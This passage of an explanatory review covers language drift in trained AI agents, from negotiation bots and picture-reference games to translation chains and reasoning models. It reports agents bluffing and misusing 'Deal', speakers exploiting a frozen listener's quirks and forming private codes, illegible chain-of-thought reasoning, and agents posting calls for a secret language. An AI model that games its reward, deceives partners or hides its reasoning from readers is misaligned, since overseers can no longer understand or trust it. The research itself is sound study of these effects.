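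The groups were small, with 10 infants completing the live Mandarin sessions and the test, 11 the English ones, 15 the video and 13 the sound recording. Kuhl and colleagues assigned infants at random within each experiment, but not between live and recorded speech, which they tested in separate experiments. The infants also paid less attention to the recordings. On a scale from 1 to 5, attention averaged 3.5 for live Mandarin, 2.8 for video and 1.5 for sound alone. This might explain why infants didn't learn from the recordings, though those who watched the video paid more attention than those who only heard the sound and learned no more. In *Is speech learning 'gated' by the social brain?*, Kuhl later developed the idea that social interaction enables language learning.

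The study supports Zhu's approach only indirectly. The live speakers weren't responding to requests, and the infants learned to hear a difference between consonants rather than to use a word to get something. The speakers may have helped by holding the infants' attention or by looking at the things they were talking about, neither of which is communicative reward.

Later studies have come closer to testing responsiveness itself, with mixed results. In the BOLD interview *The developmental scientist exploring what helps children learn language*, Sho Tsuji describes using virtual characters to separate responsiveness from other social cues, such as a smiling face. Tsuji found that responsiveness alone helps children learn words. But in *Let's Chat* (2018), a responsive person on a screen was not enough for toddlers to learn words from video. Giving children more control doesn't always help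 either. In *Word learning from a tablet app* (Ackermann, Lo and colleagues, 2020), children aged two to four learned fewer words when they chose which objects to hear about than when they had no choice.

Recordings can also teach more than the 2003 result might suggest. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes studies in which infants regained sensitivity to unfamiliar kinds of faces from videos, and to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home. These studies didn't test speech sounds, but infants lose sensitivity to those in a similar way. Older children can learn particular words from video, according to *Exposure to Language in Video and its Impact on Linguistic Development* (2024), a review of research on ages 3 to 11. Most comparisons in that review found no significant difference between video and other media, such as reading a book together.

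Children may be able to learn what some words mean from speech that isn't addressed to them. In *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (2024), infants looked at a picture for longer after hearing its name than before, and the effect was larger in older infants. These infants lived among people, so they could connect what they overheard with what was happening around them, which they couldn't do with a recording of a stranger. The result counts against the view that children need a partner who answers them to learn to understand words, but it doesn't show how much such a partner helps them learn to speak.

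No experiment on children can settle this cleanly, because it would be unethical to deprive a child of responses for a year. Partly for this reason, Tsuji, Cristia and Dupoux (2021) argue in *SCALa* for simulating learners. They distinguish between learning from patterns in speech, learning from the match between speech and the world, and learning from interaction. A simulation can remove any one of these sources. They put off designing the simulated caregiver because realistic environments that respond to the learner were hard to build, and existing attempts handled only toy problems. Choosing among three photographs is one such problem. Researchers have since turned to large language models for caregivers that can hold a conversation.

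## Freezing the fluent partner, and how language drifts anyway

In the experiments described so far, the teachers and caregivers kept their language fixed while the learner trained. Researchers sometimes let both agents learn, because two agents that adapt to each other can earn more reward than one that adapts alone. This tends to lead to language drift, in which a trained agent's words gradually depart from their conventional form, meaning or use.

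### Swapping "left" and "right"

Suppose the robot in the earlier hallway example has a partner that knows where the battery is and says "left" or "right". Both robots start out speaking correct English, both keep learning, and both earn a reward of 1 when the listener finds the battery. If they swapped the meanings of the two words, they would still earn the full reward, but a person who overheard them would always go to the wrong door.

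The change itself might seem expensive. If both robots shifted gradually, at some point each would be using the words the English way half the time and the other way half the time, and they would find the battery in only half the rounds. But a spare word gives them a cheaper route. Say they also know the word "up", which they don't need for this task:

1. The speaker occasionally tries "up" when the battery is on the left, and the listener learns to open the left door for it.
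2. The speaker stops saying "left", since "up" works as well.
3. The speaker occasionally tries "left" for the right door. The first few attempts fail, but the listener no longer hears "left" used any other way, so it relearns the word.
4. "Right" is now spare, and it replaces "up" for the left door in the same way.

The robots earn the full reward throughout, apart from a few failed experiments. Nothing encourages or prevents these steps, and a vocabulary of thousands of words has many spare ones. If the listener is frozen, step 3 never succeeds, because the listener keeps opening the left door when it hears "left".

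### Books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, froze a partner for this reason. Their agents, built at Facebook, negotiate in English to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). The whole set is worth 10 points to each side, but they value the items differently and can't see each other's values. If they don't agree, or report different deals, both get 0.

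The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a network to imitate them. The imitator wrote fluently but gave in too easily. They therefore trained it further with REINFORCE, using the points it won as the reward and a frozen copy of the imitator as its partner. They froze the partner because the language diverged from human English when both agents learned. As a further safeguard, they made one update on the human dialogues after every four updates on reward.

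They also tried planning. Before each turn, the agent drafts ten messages, simulates five continuations of the conversation for each, and sends the message with the best average result. The table gives the agent's average points first and its partner's second, counting failed negotiations as 0.

| Agent | Points against the frozen imitator | Deals reached | Points against people | Deals reached |
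|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward training and planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reward training and planning together raised the agent's score against its frozen partner from 5.4 to 8.3. Against people, the same agent averaged 4.6, slightly less than the plain imitator. It got better terms when it reached a deal (8.0 points, compared with 6.2), but nearly 43% of its negotiations ended without one. Lewis and colleagues found that agents that used reward training or planning tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn. This worked on the frozen imitator, but people often preferred to get nothing rather than give in.

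The use of at least one word also drifted. The agent that combined reward training with planning sometimes began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. In the human dialogues, such phrases usually come at the end, and the other side seldom keeps bargaining after them. The researchers suggest that the agent relied on the phrase to get its offers accepted. Freezing the partner did not prevent this because the partner had learned the same pattern from the same dialogues.

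Some agents also learned to bluff, which isn't drift, because a bluff works only if the words keep their ordinary meaning. In one negotiation over four books, two hats and a ball, the agent valued only the hats. It first asked for everything except the ball, then "conceded" the books and got all 10 points.

The press paid much more attention to the discarded experiments in which the language had diverged. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017) printed a transcript in which one agent repeats "balls have zero to me to me to me" and the other answers "i can i i everything else". News outlets soon ran headlines claiming that Facebook had shut down robots that had invented a language. Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic. The agents were rewarded for reaching their goal but not for good English, and the team stopped those experiments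 because it wanted bots that could talk to people.

Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, said the repetition might be a shorthand in which saying "the" five times meant wanting five of something. But one agent's six lines in the transcript are almost identical, so they can't have conveyed much. A spokesperson told the article's author that such conversations sometimes still ended in a deal.

Similar headlines appeared in early 2026 about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some posts called for a secret language. Kahn (*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, 2026) points out that those agents were no longer in training, so reward could not have changed their language. They were more likely imitating science fiction, and perhaps the news stories of 2017.

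### Two listeners and four kinds of speaker

A bargaining score depends on tactics as well as language, so it is a poor measure of drift. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) used a referential game with two pictures, a target and a distractor, so chance accuracy is 50%. The pictures were clip-art scenes of Jenny and Mike, like the ones Nikolaus and Fourtassi used. The two scenes were more alike in "difficult" pairs than in "easy" ones.

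The researchers first had people play, with the speaker restricted to captions that other people had written for the target. When the speaker couldn't see the distractor and picked a caption at random, the listener chose correctly in 92% of easy pairs and 81% of difficult ones. When the speaker saw both pictures and picked a discriminative caption, one that told them apart, those figures rose to 100% and 97%. Knowing English is therefore enough for a fairly good score, and taking the distractor into account adds up to 16 points. Each condition had only 50 rounds, so the 81% could be off by about 10 points either way.

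The artificial speakers trained with a joint listener, which learned at the same time as they did. The researchers also built a fixed listener by training it on captions that a program had chosen to tell the pictures apart, then freezing it. Both kinds of listener give the speaker 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. There were four kinds of speaker:

- The reward-only speaker starts with no language and develops messages of ten symbols, as in emergent communication.
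- The captions-only speaker learns to describe the target from human captions. It never sees the distractor and gets no reward.
- The third kind combines the two signals in one network. In reward fine-tuning, the captioner trains on captions first and reward afterwards. In multi-task training, it learns from both at once.
- The reranker freezes the captioner, draws 20 sentences from it, and uses reward only to learn which of them to say.

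The researchers tried two designs of reranker. One, the "product of experts", learns directly how well a sentence suits a pair of pictures, and can multiply this by the captioner's own probability for the sentence. The other, the "noisy channel", always includes the captioner's probability and learns to predict which picture a listener would choose. It resembles the speaker with an internal listener that Andy Liu and colleagues built later. These are the scores on difficult pairs, with about 400 human judgements for each speaker:

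| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.98 | not tested | 0.50 |
| Captions only, choosing the likeliest word each time | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Captions only, choosing the likeliest of 20 sentences | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Reward fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Reward fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the captioner | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
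| Multi-task, low weight on captions | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Multi-task, high weight on captions | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Product-of-experts reranker, ignoring the captioner's probabilities | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Product-of-experts reranker, using them | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Human captions, chosen at random | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Human captions, chosen by a program to be discriminative | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
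| Human captions, product-of-experts reranker | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Human captions, noisy-channel reranker | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The reward-only speaker did best with its own partner, but people could only guess at what it meant. Fine-tuning and multi-task training also raised success with the joint listener, but people understood these speakers less well than the plain captioner, which was trained without reward.

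Reranking avoids most of this because reward can't change the sentences. But each score comes from 400 judgements and is uncertain by about four points either way. So among the rerankers that used the captioner's sentences, only the noisy channel clearly beat the plain captioner. Better sentences also helped, and people picked the right picture 93% of the time when the product-of-experts reranker chose among human captions.

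A reranker can only choose from the sentences its captioner generates. If only one in 100 of a model's sentences would suit the situation, a sample of 20 has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of including a suitable one. For this reason, Lazaridou and colleagues expected the method to do poorly with general language models, which would generate many irrelevant sentences.

### Form, meaning and use

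Their taxonomy distinguishes three types of drift, which need different measures.

Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar. A language model that doesn't see the picture measures it by computing the log-probability of the speaker's message, log p(m). The plain captioner's messages averaged −8.6. Reward fine-tuning lowered the average to −442, producing messages such as "it is camping camping" followed by many more repetitions of "camping". With the penalty for departing from the captioner, the average was −11.75, which makes a typical message about 23 times less probable than one of the captioner's. The measure sums the log-probabilities of the words, so longer messages also tend to score lower.

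Semantic drift is a mismatch between a message's literal meaning and the target. One reranker used "tree" to mean the ground, so it produced "the tent is in the tree", which is grammatical but describes the wrong thing. To detect drift, the researchers used a model that takes the target image as input and computes log p(m | i), the log probability of message m given image i. They also counted the words and three-word sequences that a message shared with the human captions. These counts only approximate drift, because a correct description that appears in no caption also lowers the overlap.

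In pragmatic drift, the sentence is fluent and true, but the speaker and its partner use it to convey something a person wouldn't understand from it. The measure is the joint listener's success minus people's. For the reward-only speaker this is 0.98 − 0.50 = 0.48, although that speaker's messages had no literal meaning in English.

To see whether pragmatic drift can occur alone, Lazaridou and colleagues let a reranker choose only among human captions of the target, which were all correct English. They then allowed training to change more and more of the two agents:

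| Parts that reward could change in the agents | Joint listener | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reranker | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| The reranker and the speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| The reranker and both agents' image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

In one round the speaker said "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People could only guess, but the joint listener chose correctly. The speaker and listener may have come to use the sentence for a yellow hat, or for the darker picture.

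Agents can easily set up such a private meaning. When the listener is choosing between two pictures, it needs only a yes-or-no signal. If each scene has several true captions, a speaker could mention a hat whenever the target is the darker picture and something else whenever it is the lighter one. Every sentence would be true, but the listener would identify the target by which sentence the speaker chose. The symbols that Bouchacourt and Baroni tested in 2018 probably worked similarly, although they didn't look like English.

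The difference in scores is an imperfect measure because it also depends on how good the joint listener is. People understood randomly chosen human captions better than the joint listener did (0.81 compared with 0.74). A speaker with a weak joint listener could therefore have drifted somewhat before the difference rose above zero.

### What a frozen listener lets through

The fixed listener can't agree to a private meaning, because it doesn't learn. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers with it:

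| Speaker | People, after training with the joint listener | People, after training with the fixed listener | Fixed listener, after training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning with penalty | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Multi-task, low weight on captions | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Product-of-experts reranker, ignoring the captioner's probabilities | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

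Freezing the listener helped two of the speakers by five or six points and made no clear difference to the other two. The fine-tuned speaker still did no better with people than the captioner it started from.

The fixed listener also became a worse guide to how well people would understand a speaker. Its scores matched human scores exactly when the speakers had trained with a different listener (0.71 for the multi-task speaker and 0.81 for the product-of-experts reranker). After these speakers had trained with the fixed listener, it overrated them by 12 and 7 points respectively, because they had learned something that worked on this listener in particular.

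Suppose a frozen listener picks the right photograph 90% of the time when it hears "a dog on a sofa", and people do so 95% of the time. Suppose also that, by an accident of its training, the listener picks correctly 97% of the time when it hears "sofa sofa dog", compared with 80% for people. A speaker rewarded for the listener's correct picks will then learn to prefer "sofa sofa dog". Any trained listener probably has many such quirks, and a speaker that tries many thousands of messages is likely to find some of them. Repeated demands worked on the frozen negotiator in the same way, and Zhu's reward-only speaker lost fluency even though its caregiver was frozen.

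Freezing does limit the damage. A frozen listener has quirks from the start but doesn't develop more, whereas a listener trained jointly with the speaker can learn to accept almost any code. The noisy-channel reranker was least able to exploit the frozen listener's quirks, since it could output only sentences a captioner would produce and had to favour the more probable ones.

### Penalties and pictures

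The penalty in reward fine-tuning makes drift expensive. In its usual form, the speaker maximizes

E[R(m)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R(m) is the reward for message m, π₀ is the original model, π is the current one and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(m) / π₀(m)) over the messages that the current model produces.

In the two-robot example, suppose that when the battery is on the left, the original speaker says "left" 98% of the time and "right" 2% of the time. A speaker that has swapped the words and always says "right" has a divergence of ln(1/0.02), or about 3.9. One that always says "left" has a divergence of about 0.02. With β at 0.1, the reward per round is 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 for the swapped code and 0.998 for English, so swapping the words now reduces the reward.

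The speaker that maximizes this objective gives each message a probability proportional to

π₀(m) · exp(R(m) / β)

Suppose an ordinary sentence has an original probability of 0.1 and earns a reward of 0.8, while a bizarre one has an original probability of one in a million but earns 1 by exploiting a quirk of the listener. With β at 0.1, the ordinary sentence is about 13,500 times as likely as the bizarre one, but with β at 0.01, the bizarre one is about 4,900 times as likely. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to prevent such exploits without keeping the speaker from learning much.

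In the experiment with Jenny and Mike, the penalty raised people's success from 62% to 69% and largely repaired the grammar, but the plain captioner still did better. The penalty can't prevent private meanings like the one for "Mike has a hat", because the captioner might well produce that sentence anyway.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, tried to protect meaning directly. Their first agent translates French into English, and the second translates that English into German. Both had already learned to translate from human examples. They then trained the agents together on photo captions, rewarding the first when its English led the second to give the correct German a high probability. They compared the English with human captions using BLEU (scored here out of 100). A falling English score indicates drift, and a rising German score indicates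 success at the task.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original lessons | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn from reward | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, with a reward for matching the photo | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both learn, with a reward for fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both learn, with both extra rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |

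With no extra reward, the German score rose by eight points while the English score fell by more than half. The English caption for an old man in a black jacket became "a old teaching black watching on the table", with "table" then repeated. The caption no longer contained "man", but the second agent's German did. In one run, "punk" came to mean "child" and appeared in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child". Nothing in the training data connected the two words, so "punk" was a spare word, like "up" in the robots' game.

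The fluency reward came from a language model that scored how probable the English was. This reward repaired much of the form but not all of the meaning, and the English in the example left out the jacket's colour. The agent also overused quotation marks, which are common in the text many language models learn from. The grounding reward came from a separately trained model that scored how well the English matched the photo. It did little for the English on its own, but together with the fluency reward it produced a correct sentence about the black jacket. Lee and colleagues found no cases like "punk" when they used both rewards.

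Adding pictures to the fluency reward improved results by only one to two BLEU points, depending on the language model. A picture also can't reveal that agents are using a true sentence to mean something else, since "Mike has a hat" would still match the photo. And the model that scores the match is also frozen, so the speaker could learn to exploit its quirks.

Later work went back to human examples. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) starts with a model trained on human data, then alternates between imitation and training on the task. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) combined this method with one that mixes recorded data into self-play, because each had its own weakness.

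### Reasoning that only the model has to read

Drift has since appeared in large language models. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers often train them with reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. The same network writes the reasoning and uses it to answer, and training changes both abilities together. This is much like training a speaker jointly with its listener, and no outsider has to understand the words.

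Sullivan and Koller (2026) collect several examples of language drift in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from 2025, mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, though this may not strictly be drift, since bilingual people do it too. In a test, OpenAI's GPT-5 produced reasoning that included the line "Ear illusions." Other researchers found in 2025 that reasoning models did considerably worse when the illegible passages were removed, so the passages were apparently useful. Users also see milder changes. Some run Claude's terse prose through a translator that turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge".

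Sullivan and Koller define a model's drift as its average divergence from human language:

LD(π) = E_x[KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))]

Here x is a question, and P is the probability that a particular chain of thought and answer would follow it in human language. They prove that imitating a fixed dataset keeps this measure of drift below some finite limit. Training on correct answers alone sets no limit, because the reasoning can change in any way that leaves the answers right. They also prove that loosening any cap on drift raises the maximum reward. They conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up some performance.

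That conclusion goes further than the proof. The definition counts answers as well as reasoning, so a model drifts just by making fewer mistakes than people. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model that is right 99% of the time has a drift of at least 0.14 from its answers alone. If it errs once in a million times, its drift is at least 1.06, and if it never errs, its drift is infinite, even if all its reasoning is in plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They argue that this still matters, because if a chain of thought reads like a person's mistaken reasoning but is followed by a right answer, it must have taken on a new meaning. But the theorem doesn't rule out that a model could instead learn to write correct reasoning that people can follow.

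The practical evidence for a trade-off is more direct. DeepSeek's developers made R1-Zero's reasoning more readable by penalizing mixed language, but performance fell. So developers can curb drift, but this one case doesn't show how much performance they would have to give up in general.

Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on school mathematics problems, using either imitation or reward for correct answers. They cut each chain of thought at ten points and had other language models guess the final answer from the part before the cut, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation, but for Qwen there was almost no difference. One Llama model, asked about a $100 visit to a dog groomer, wrote that "The cost of the dog is $100" and still got the right answer.

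Before this training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems, while Llama and Gemma could solve very few. The researchers think drift occurs when a model has to discover a new way of solving a task, not when it only has to use an ability it already has. Three models and one set of problems are thin evidence, but the idea would fit with drift appearing in the strongest reasoning models, which train on the hardest tasks.

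They then had models read each other's reasoning. The models were of the same type and trained on the same problems, but with different random numbers. Among both Llama and Gemma models, those trained by reward had more trouble following each other than those trained by imitation. Each reward-trained model had apparently drifted in its own direction, so a model may not reliably interpret the reasoning of another with the same training.

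## Learning from a small sample of the fixed language

A scripted teacher or a frozen network can keep answering for as long as training takes, but a person can't. At the rates measured in BabyAI, a person would need hundreds of hours to demonstrate a single simple task. Researchers can avoid most of this work by recording people once, then letting learning agents practise with each other in self-play. The recordings are then the agents' only examples of English, and there may be few of them.

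In *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) studied how best to combine recordings with practice. They call the combination supervised self-play.

### Two constraints on a language

Lowe and colleagues describe learning as a search for a language that agrees with the recorded examples and lets the agents that use it earn a high reward.

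Examples and the need for a full reward each reduce the number of languages the learner has to consider, and together they reduce it further. With ten colours and ten words, there are 10¹⁰ ways to give each colour a word, and each way is a possible language. If the learner has heard the right words for four of the colours, 10⁶ languages remain, because each of the other six colours could still have any word. If it has no examples but needs a full reward, every colour must have a different word, which leaves 10! = 3,628,800 languages. With both constraints, 6! = 720 remain.

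The researchers used two games. In the first, an object has six properties, such as shape and colour, each with ten possible values, so there are a million possible objects. The speaker describes the object in six words, and the listener has to reconstruct it. The agents have to learn an artificial language with 60 words, one for each value. In the second game, the speaker describes a photograph in English and the listener has to pick it out from nine distractors, so chance accuracy is 10%. The examples are human captions, but the agents' vocabulary is only 100 words. In both games, the researchers measured how well a trained listener understood a speaker of the fixed language.

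They compared several training schedules:

- **Practice first:** the agents invent a language through self-play, then learn from the examples.
- **Examples first:** the agents learn from the examples, then practise until they stop improving.
- **Random mixing:** chance decides whether each training step uses examples or practice.
- **Alternation:** after a first phase on the examples, the agents switch back and forth between practice and examples.
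- **Alternation with freezing:** this is the same, but the speaker stops changing after the first phase. In a variant, it freezes only some of the time, at random.

### Learning first, practising afterwards

Using all the examples before any practice worked best. In the object game, the agents then needed fewer examples in total to reach 95% accuracy. In the photograph game, this order gave the highest accuracy with 10,000 captions in total. The result went against a common plan in research on emergent communication, which was to let agents invent a language and translate it into a human one later.

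Lowe and colleagues give three reasons. The first is that inventing a language is hard. While the speaker's words are random, the listener does best to ignore them, and while the listener ignores them, the speaker has no reason to use them consistently. A few examples of the fixed language can help the agents get past this problem.

An invented language is also unlikely to resemble the one people use. In the photograph game, agents learned to understand each other whether they started with 1,000 captions or 10,000, but those that started with 10,000 understood English much better. In the object game, supervised self-play did better than learning from the examples alone only when the agents had at least 17 examples before they began to practise. The researchers estimate that a person could work out the whole language from 14 well-chosen examples, though this estimate is rough. If the words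 always come in the same order, 11 would be enough, because ten objects can show every value between them and an eleventh can show which position belongs to which property.

The last reason is that agents make poor use of what they invented when they later learn from examples. To test the most favorable case for invention, the researchers wrote 50 languages with the same structure as the target language but different words and word orders. They trained an agent on all 50, then gave it examples of the target. It still needed three times as many examples as an agent that learned from the examples first.

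### Known and unknown words

Lowe and colleagues studied this last problem using a single property with ten values. If the values are colours, the recordings might include the words for red, blue, green and yellow.

An agent that starts with the recordings gets these four words right. If it then says "red" for purple during practice, the attempt fails because the listener chooses red. The agent therefore moves towards unused words until each of the ten colours has its own. The four known words stay correct because they already work.

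An agent that starts with practice might settle on "red" for purple. It then learns from the recordings to say "red" for red, but purple isn't in them, so it keeps saying "red" for purple too. If the invented code was random, each of the six colours missing from the recordings has a 4 in 10 chance of having one of the four known words, so on average 2.4 of them will share a word with a known colour. The resulting language isn't English, and it no longer works between the agents because some words name more than one colour.

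However, an agent can't learn from practice which of the unused words means purple. If the first agent ends up with one of the 720 remaining languages at random, it will get one of the six unknown words right on average, so an English speaker would understand it for 5 colours out of 10. The second agent averages 4 + 6 × 0.1 = 4.6, which is hardly worse. The order matters more when the sample is nearly complete. With nine known words, the first agent has only one word left for the tenth colour and gets all ten right, while the second averages 9.1. So practice helps by ruling words out, and it can rule out only a few when the sample is very small.

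### Returning to the recordings

Agents still need the examples after first learning from them. In the photograph game, agents that finished with the captions before practising did much worse than agents that kept returning to them. Most rounds of practice made the listener worse at understanding English, but the next round of captions more than made up for the loss. Lowe and colleagues compare practice to regularization, which stops a network from fitting a small set of examples too closely.

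Freezing the speaker helped slightly, probably because it reduced drift during practice. But the schedules that kept using the captions differed little, and the researchers doubted that their ranking would hold for other tasks. The evidence for starting with the examples is much stronger than that for any particular way of continuing.

### Populations of learners

Many languages may satisfy both constraints, and agents that start from different random numbers end up with different ones. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents in the photograph game, then trained a single new agent to imitate them. It understood English considerably better than an agent from ordinary supervised self-play. Having all 50 vote worked better still, though it takes far more computing. If three listeners are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority vote will be right about 78%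 of the time. Agents that learn from the same captions probably share some mistakes, which would limit the gain.

Training with a population of speakers can also teach an agent to pick up new languages quickly. In *Seeded self-play for language learning*, Gupta, Lowe and colleagues (2019) used meta-learning, or learning to learn. They trained a listener with many speakers, each with its own language, so that it could adapt to a new speaker from a few examples. In a small object game, an untrained listener needed about 150 examples of a new speaker's language to reach 95% accuracy. A listener trained on scripted languages needed 60. With seeded self-play, in which the speakers had learned from a small set of recordings and then practised, the listener needed 20. The listener had to train with a variety of speakers. With only five, it became too specialised and got worse with new ones as training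 continued. Gupta and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the "human" language in the game was an artificial code.

The agents in a fixed population may become too similar as they adapt to each other. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, therefore let the population grow:

1. A speaker and a listener learn from 5,000 human captions.
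2. A second listener trains to adapt quickly to every speaker in the population, which at first has only one.
3. The newest speaker practises with that listener, then goes back to the captions.
4. The changed speaker joins the population, the earlier versions stay, and the process repeats from step 2.

The number of listeners grows in the same way, and a second speaker trains with them. In a photograph game with nine distractors, the resulting speaker's captions scored 29.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human captions, compared with 24.2 for training on captions alone and 26.1 for supervised self-play with a single pair. People also played 1,000 games as listeners and 400 as speakers, and the growing population produced the best partners in both roles. On photographs from a different collection, its agents succeeded in 70.2% of games, compared with 65.3% for agents that had learned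 from that collection's own captions but had never practised.

In a second game, the speaker described English sentences in German. The growing population raised its BLEU score from 20.8 to 25.2, but most of that gain was possible without any practice. A speaker that had never practised reached 24.6 when it sampled each word from its 40 most probable choices instead of always taking the most probable one.

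### A teacher for each generation

Supervised self-play depends on the original recordings throughout training. The method in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* uses them only at the start. It borrows from research on how languages change as each generation of people learns from the one before. The researchers tested it in Lee and colleagues' translation game, which goes from French through English to German. Each generation goes as follows:

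1. The current agents, called the students, have already learned from human translations. The program copies them to make teachers.
2. The teachers practise together for 4,000 steps, and training rewards them only for good German. Their English begins to drift.
3. The first teacher translates new French sentences into English, always choosing its most probable next word.
4. The first student imitates these translations for 200 steps.
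5. The second student practises translating the first student's English for 300 steps, while the first student stays frozen.
6. The program discards the teachers, and the students begin the next generation.

The short imitation phase is meant to pass on regular habits, which a student can learn quickly, and filter out odd ones. It probably also helps that the teacher always says its most probable word. If a teacher that has started to drift gives "child" a probability of 0.6 and "punk" a probability of 0.4, it will say only "child", so the student never encounters the new habit. If practice had gone on until "punk" reached 0.6, the student would hear only "punk". In a simpler object game, too much practice per generation did give poor results. Long imitation also did harm in that game when the student copied all of the teacher's probabilities, but not when it copied only the teacher's chosen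 words.

The table compares the method with several others. The last column shows how often a separate model, given the English, picked the matching photograph out of 20, so chance is 5%.

| Training after the original lessons | English BLEU | German BLEU | Correct photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 15.7 | 21.9% |
| Only the second agent learns | 29.4 | 22.0 | 21.9% |
| Both practise, with no protection | 14.5 | 27.1 | 9.7% |
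| Supervised self-play, weight of 0.1 on human examples | 19.2 | 27.4 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, weight of 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, weight of 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 | 21.7% |

Freezing the first agent kept the English intact, but its German score was about six points lower than with seeded iterated learning. Supervised self-play with a weight of 1 scored one point lower in German and slightly higher in English, so the advantage of seeded iterated learning is small when the weight is well chosen.

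The English stayed close to its original quality only while the generations continued. When the researchers stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and had the agents only practise, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept rising.

They also asked 22 people to compare pairs of English translations. People clearly preferred seeded iterated learning to unprotected practice. They also chose it over the untouched starting model 60% of the time when they could see the French original, but only 41% of the time when they saw just the English. This could mean that practice made the translations more accurate but less fluent. However, both of these preferences could be due to chance, as could the difference between seeded iterated learning and supervised self-play.

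Lu and colleagues later found a problem with each method. In supervised self-play, the agents' English suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 training steps, and giving the human examples more weight only delayed this. The human examples came from translated talks, while the agents practised on photo captions. Around the time of the collapse, the two kinds of training began to push the network's parameters in opposite directions. Seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but its agents gave real human translations a lower probability, presumably because the agents never trained on human translations again.

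To solve this, they let the teachers train on the human examples during practice and left the students' imitation phase unchanged. The combined method avoided the collapse and ended with the highest English score, but it still didn't predict human translations as well as supervised self-play did.

### From listening to speaking

People training a household robot may be happy to ask it for coffee but less willing to fetch things for it so that it can practise asking. The robot would then learn to understand requests but not to make them. In *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition*, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) tested whether an agent that had learned a language in one role could learn to use it in the other through practice.

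Their learner always plays the same role in a referential game with a scripted fluent partner. After each round, it plays both roles with itself. If it has learned to listen, its listening half can already roughly interpret the words, and can reward its speaking half for using them correctly. The fluent partner keeps correcting the listening half, so the two halves can't easily develop a private code.

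The researchers used two sets of items. The "shapes" had three properties with ten possible values each, and the partner named all three. The "concepts" were things such as pelicans and forks, with 597 possible attributes, and the partner mentioned only the attributes that best distinguished the target. The table gives results for transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Chance accuracy is 20%.

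| Items | Role with the partner | Role in the test | Without self-play | With self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Speaker | Listener | 17.5% | 100% |
| Shapes | Listener | Speaker | 24.9% | 100% |
| Concepts | Speaker | Listener | 24.3% | 88.4% |
| Concepts | Listener | Speaker | 23.5% | 48.7% |

The language carried over perfectly when descriptions were complete, but less well from listening to speaking when the partner left things out, as people do. A listener that hears "has wings" only when wings distinguish the target gets little evidence about everything else that has wings. Self-play also made the agent that had learned to listen to descriptions of concepts worse at that role, and its score fell from 97.7% to 86.6%.

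The transformers needed the fluent partner to learn the right words. When Lovering and Pavlick replaced it with a second learner, the transformers still scored 98.8% on shapes after switching roles. But they gave words different meanings when speaking than when listening, and they never learned to tell shapes such as triangles and squares apart.

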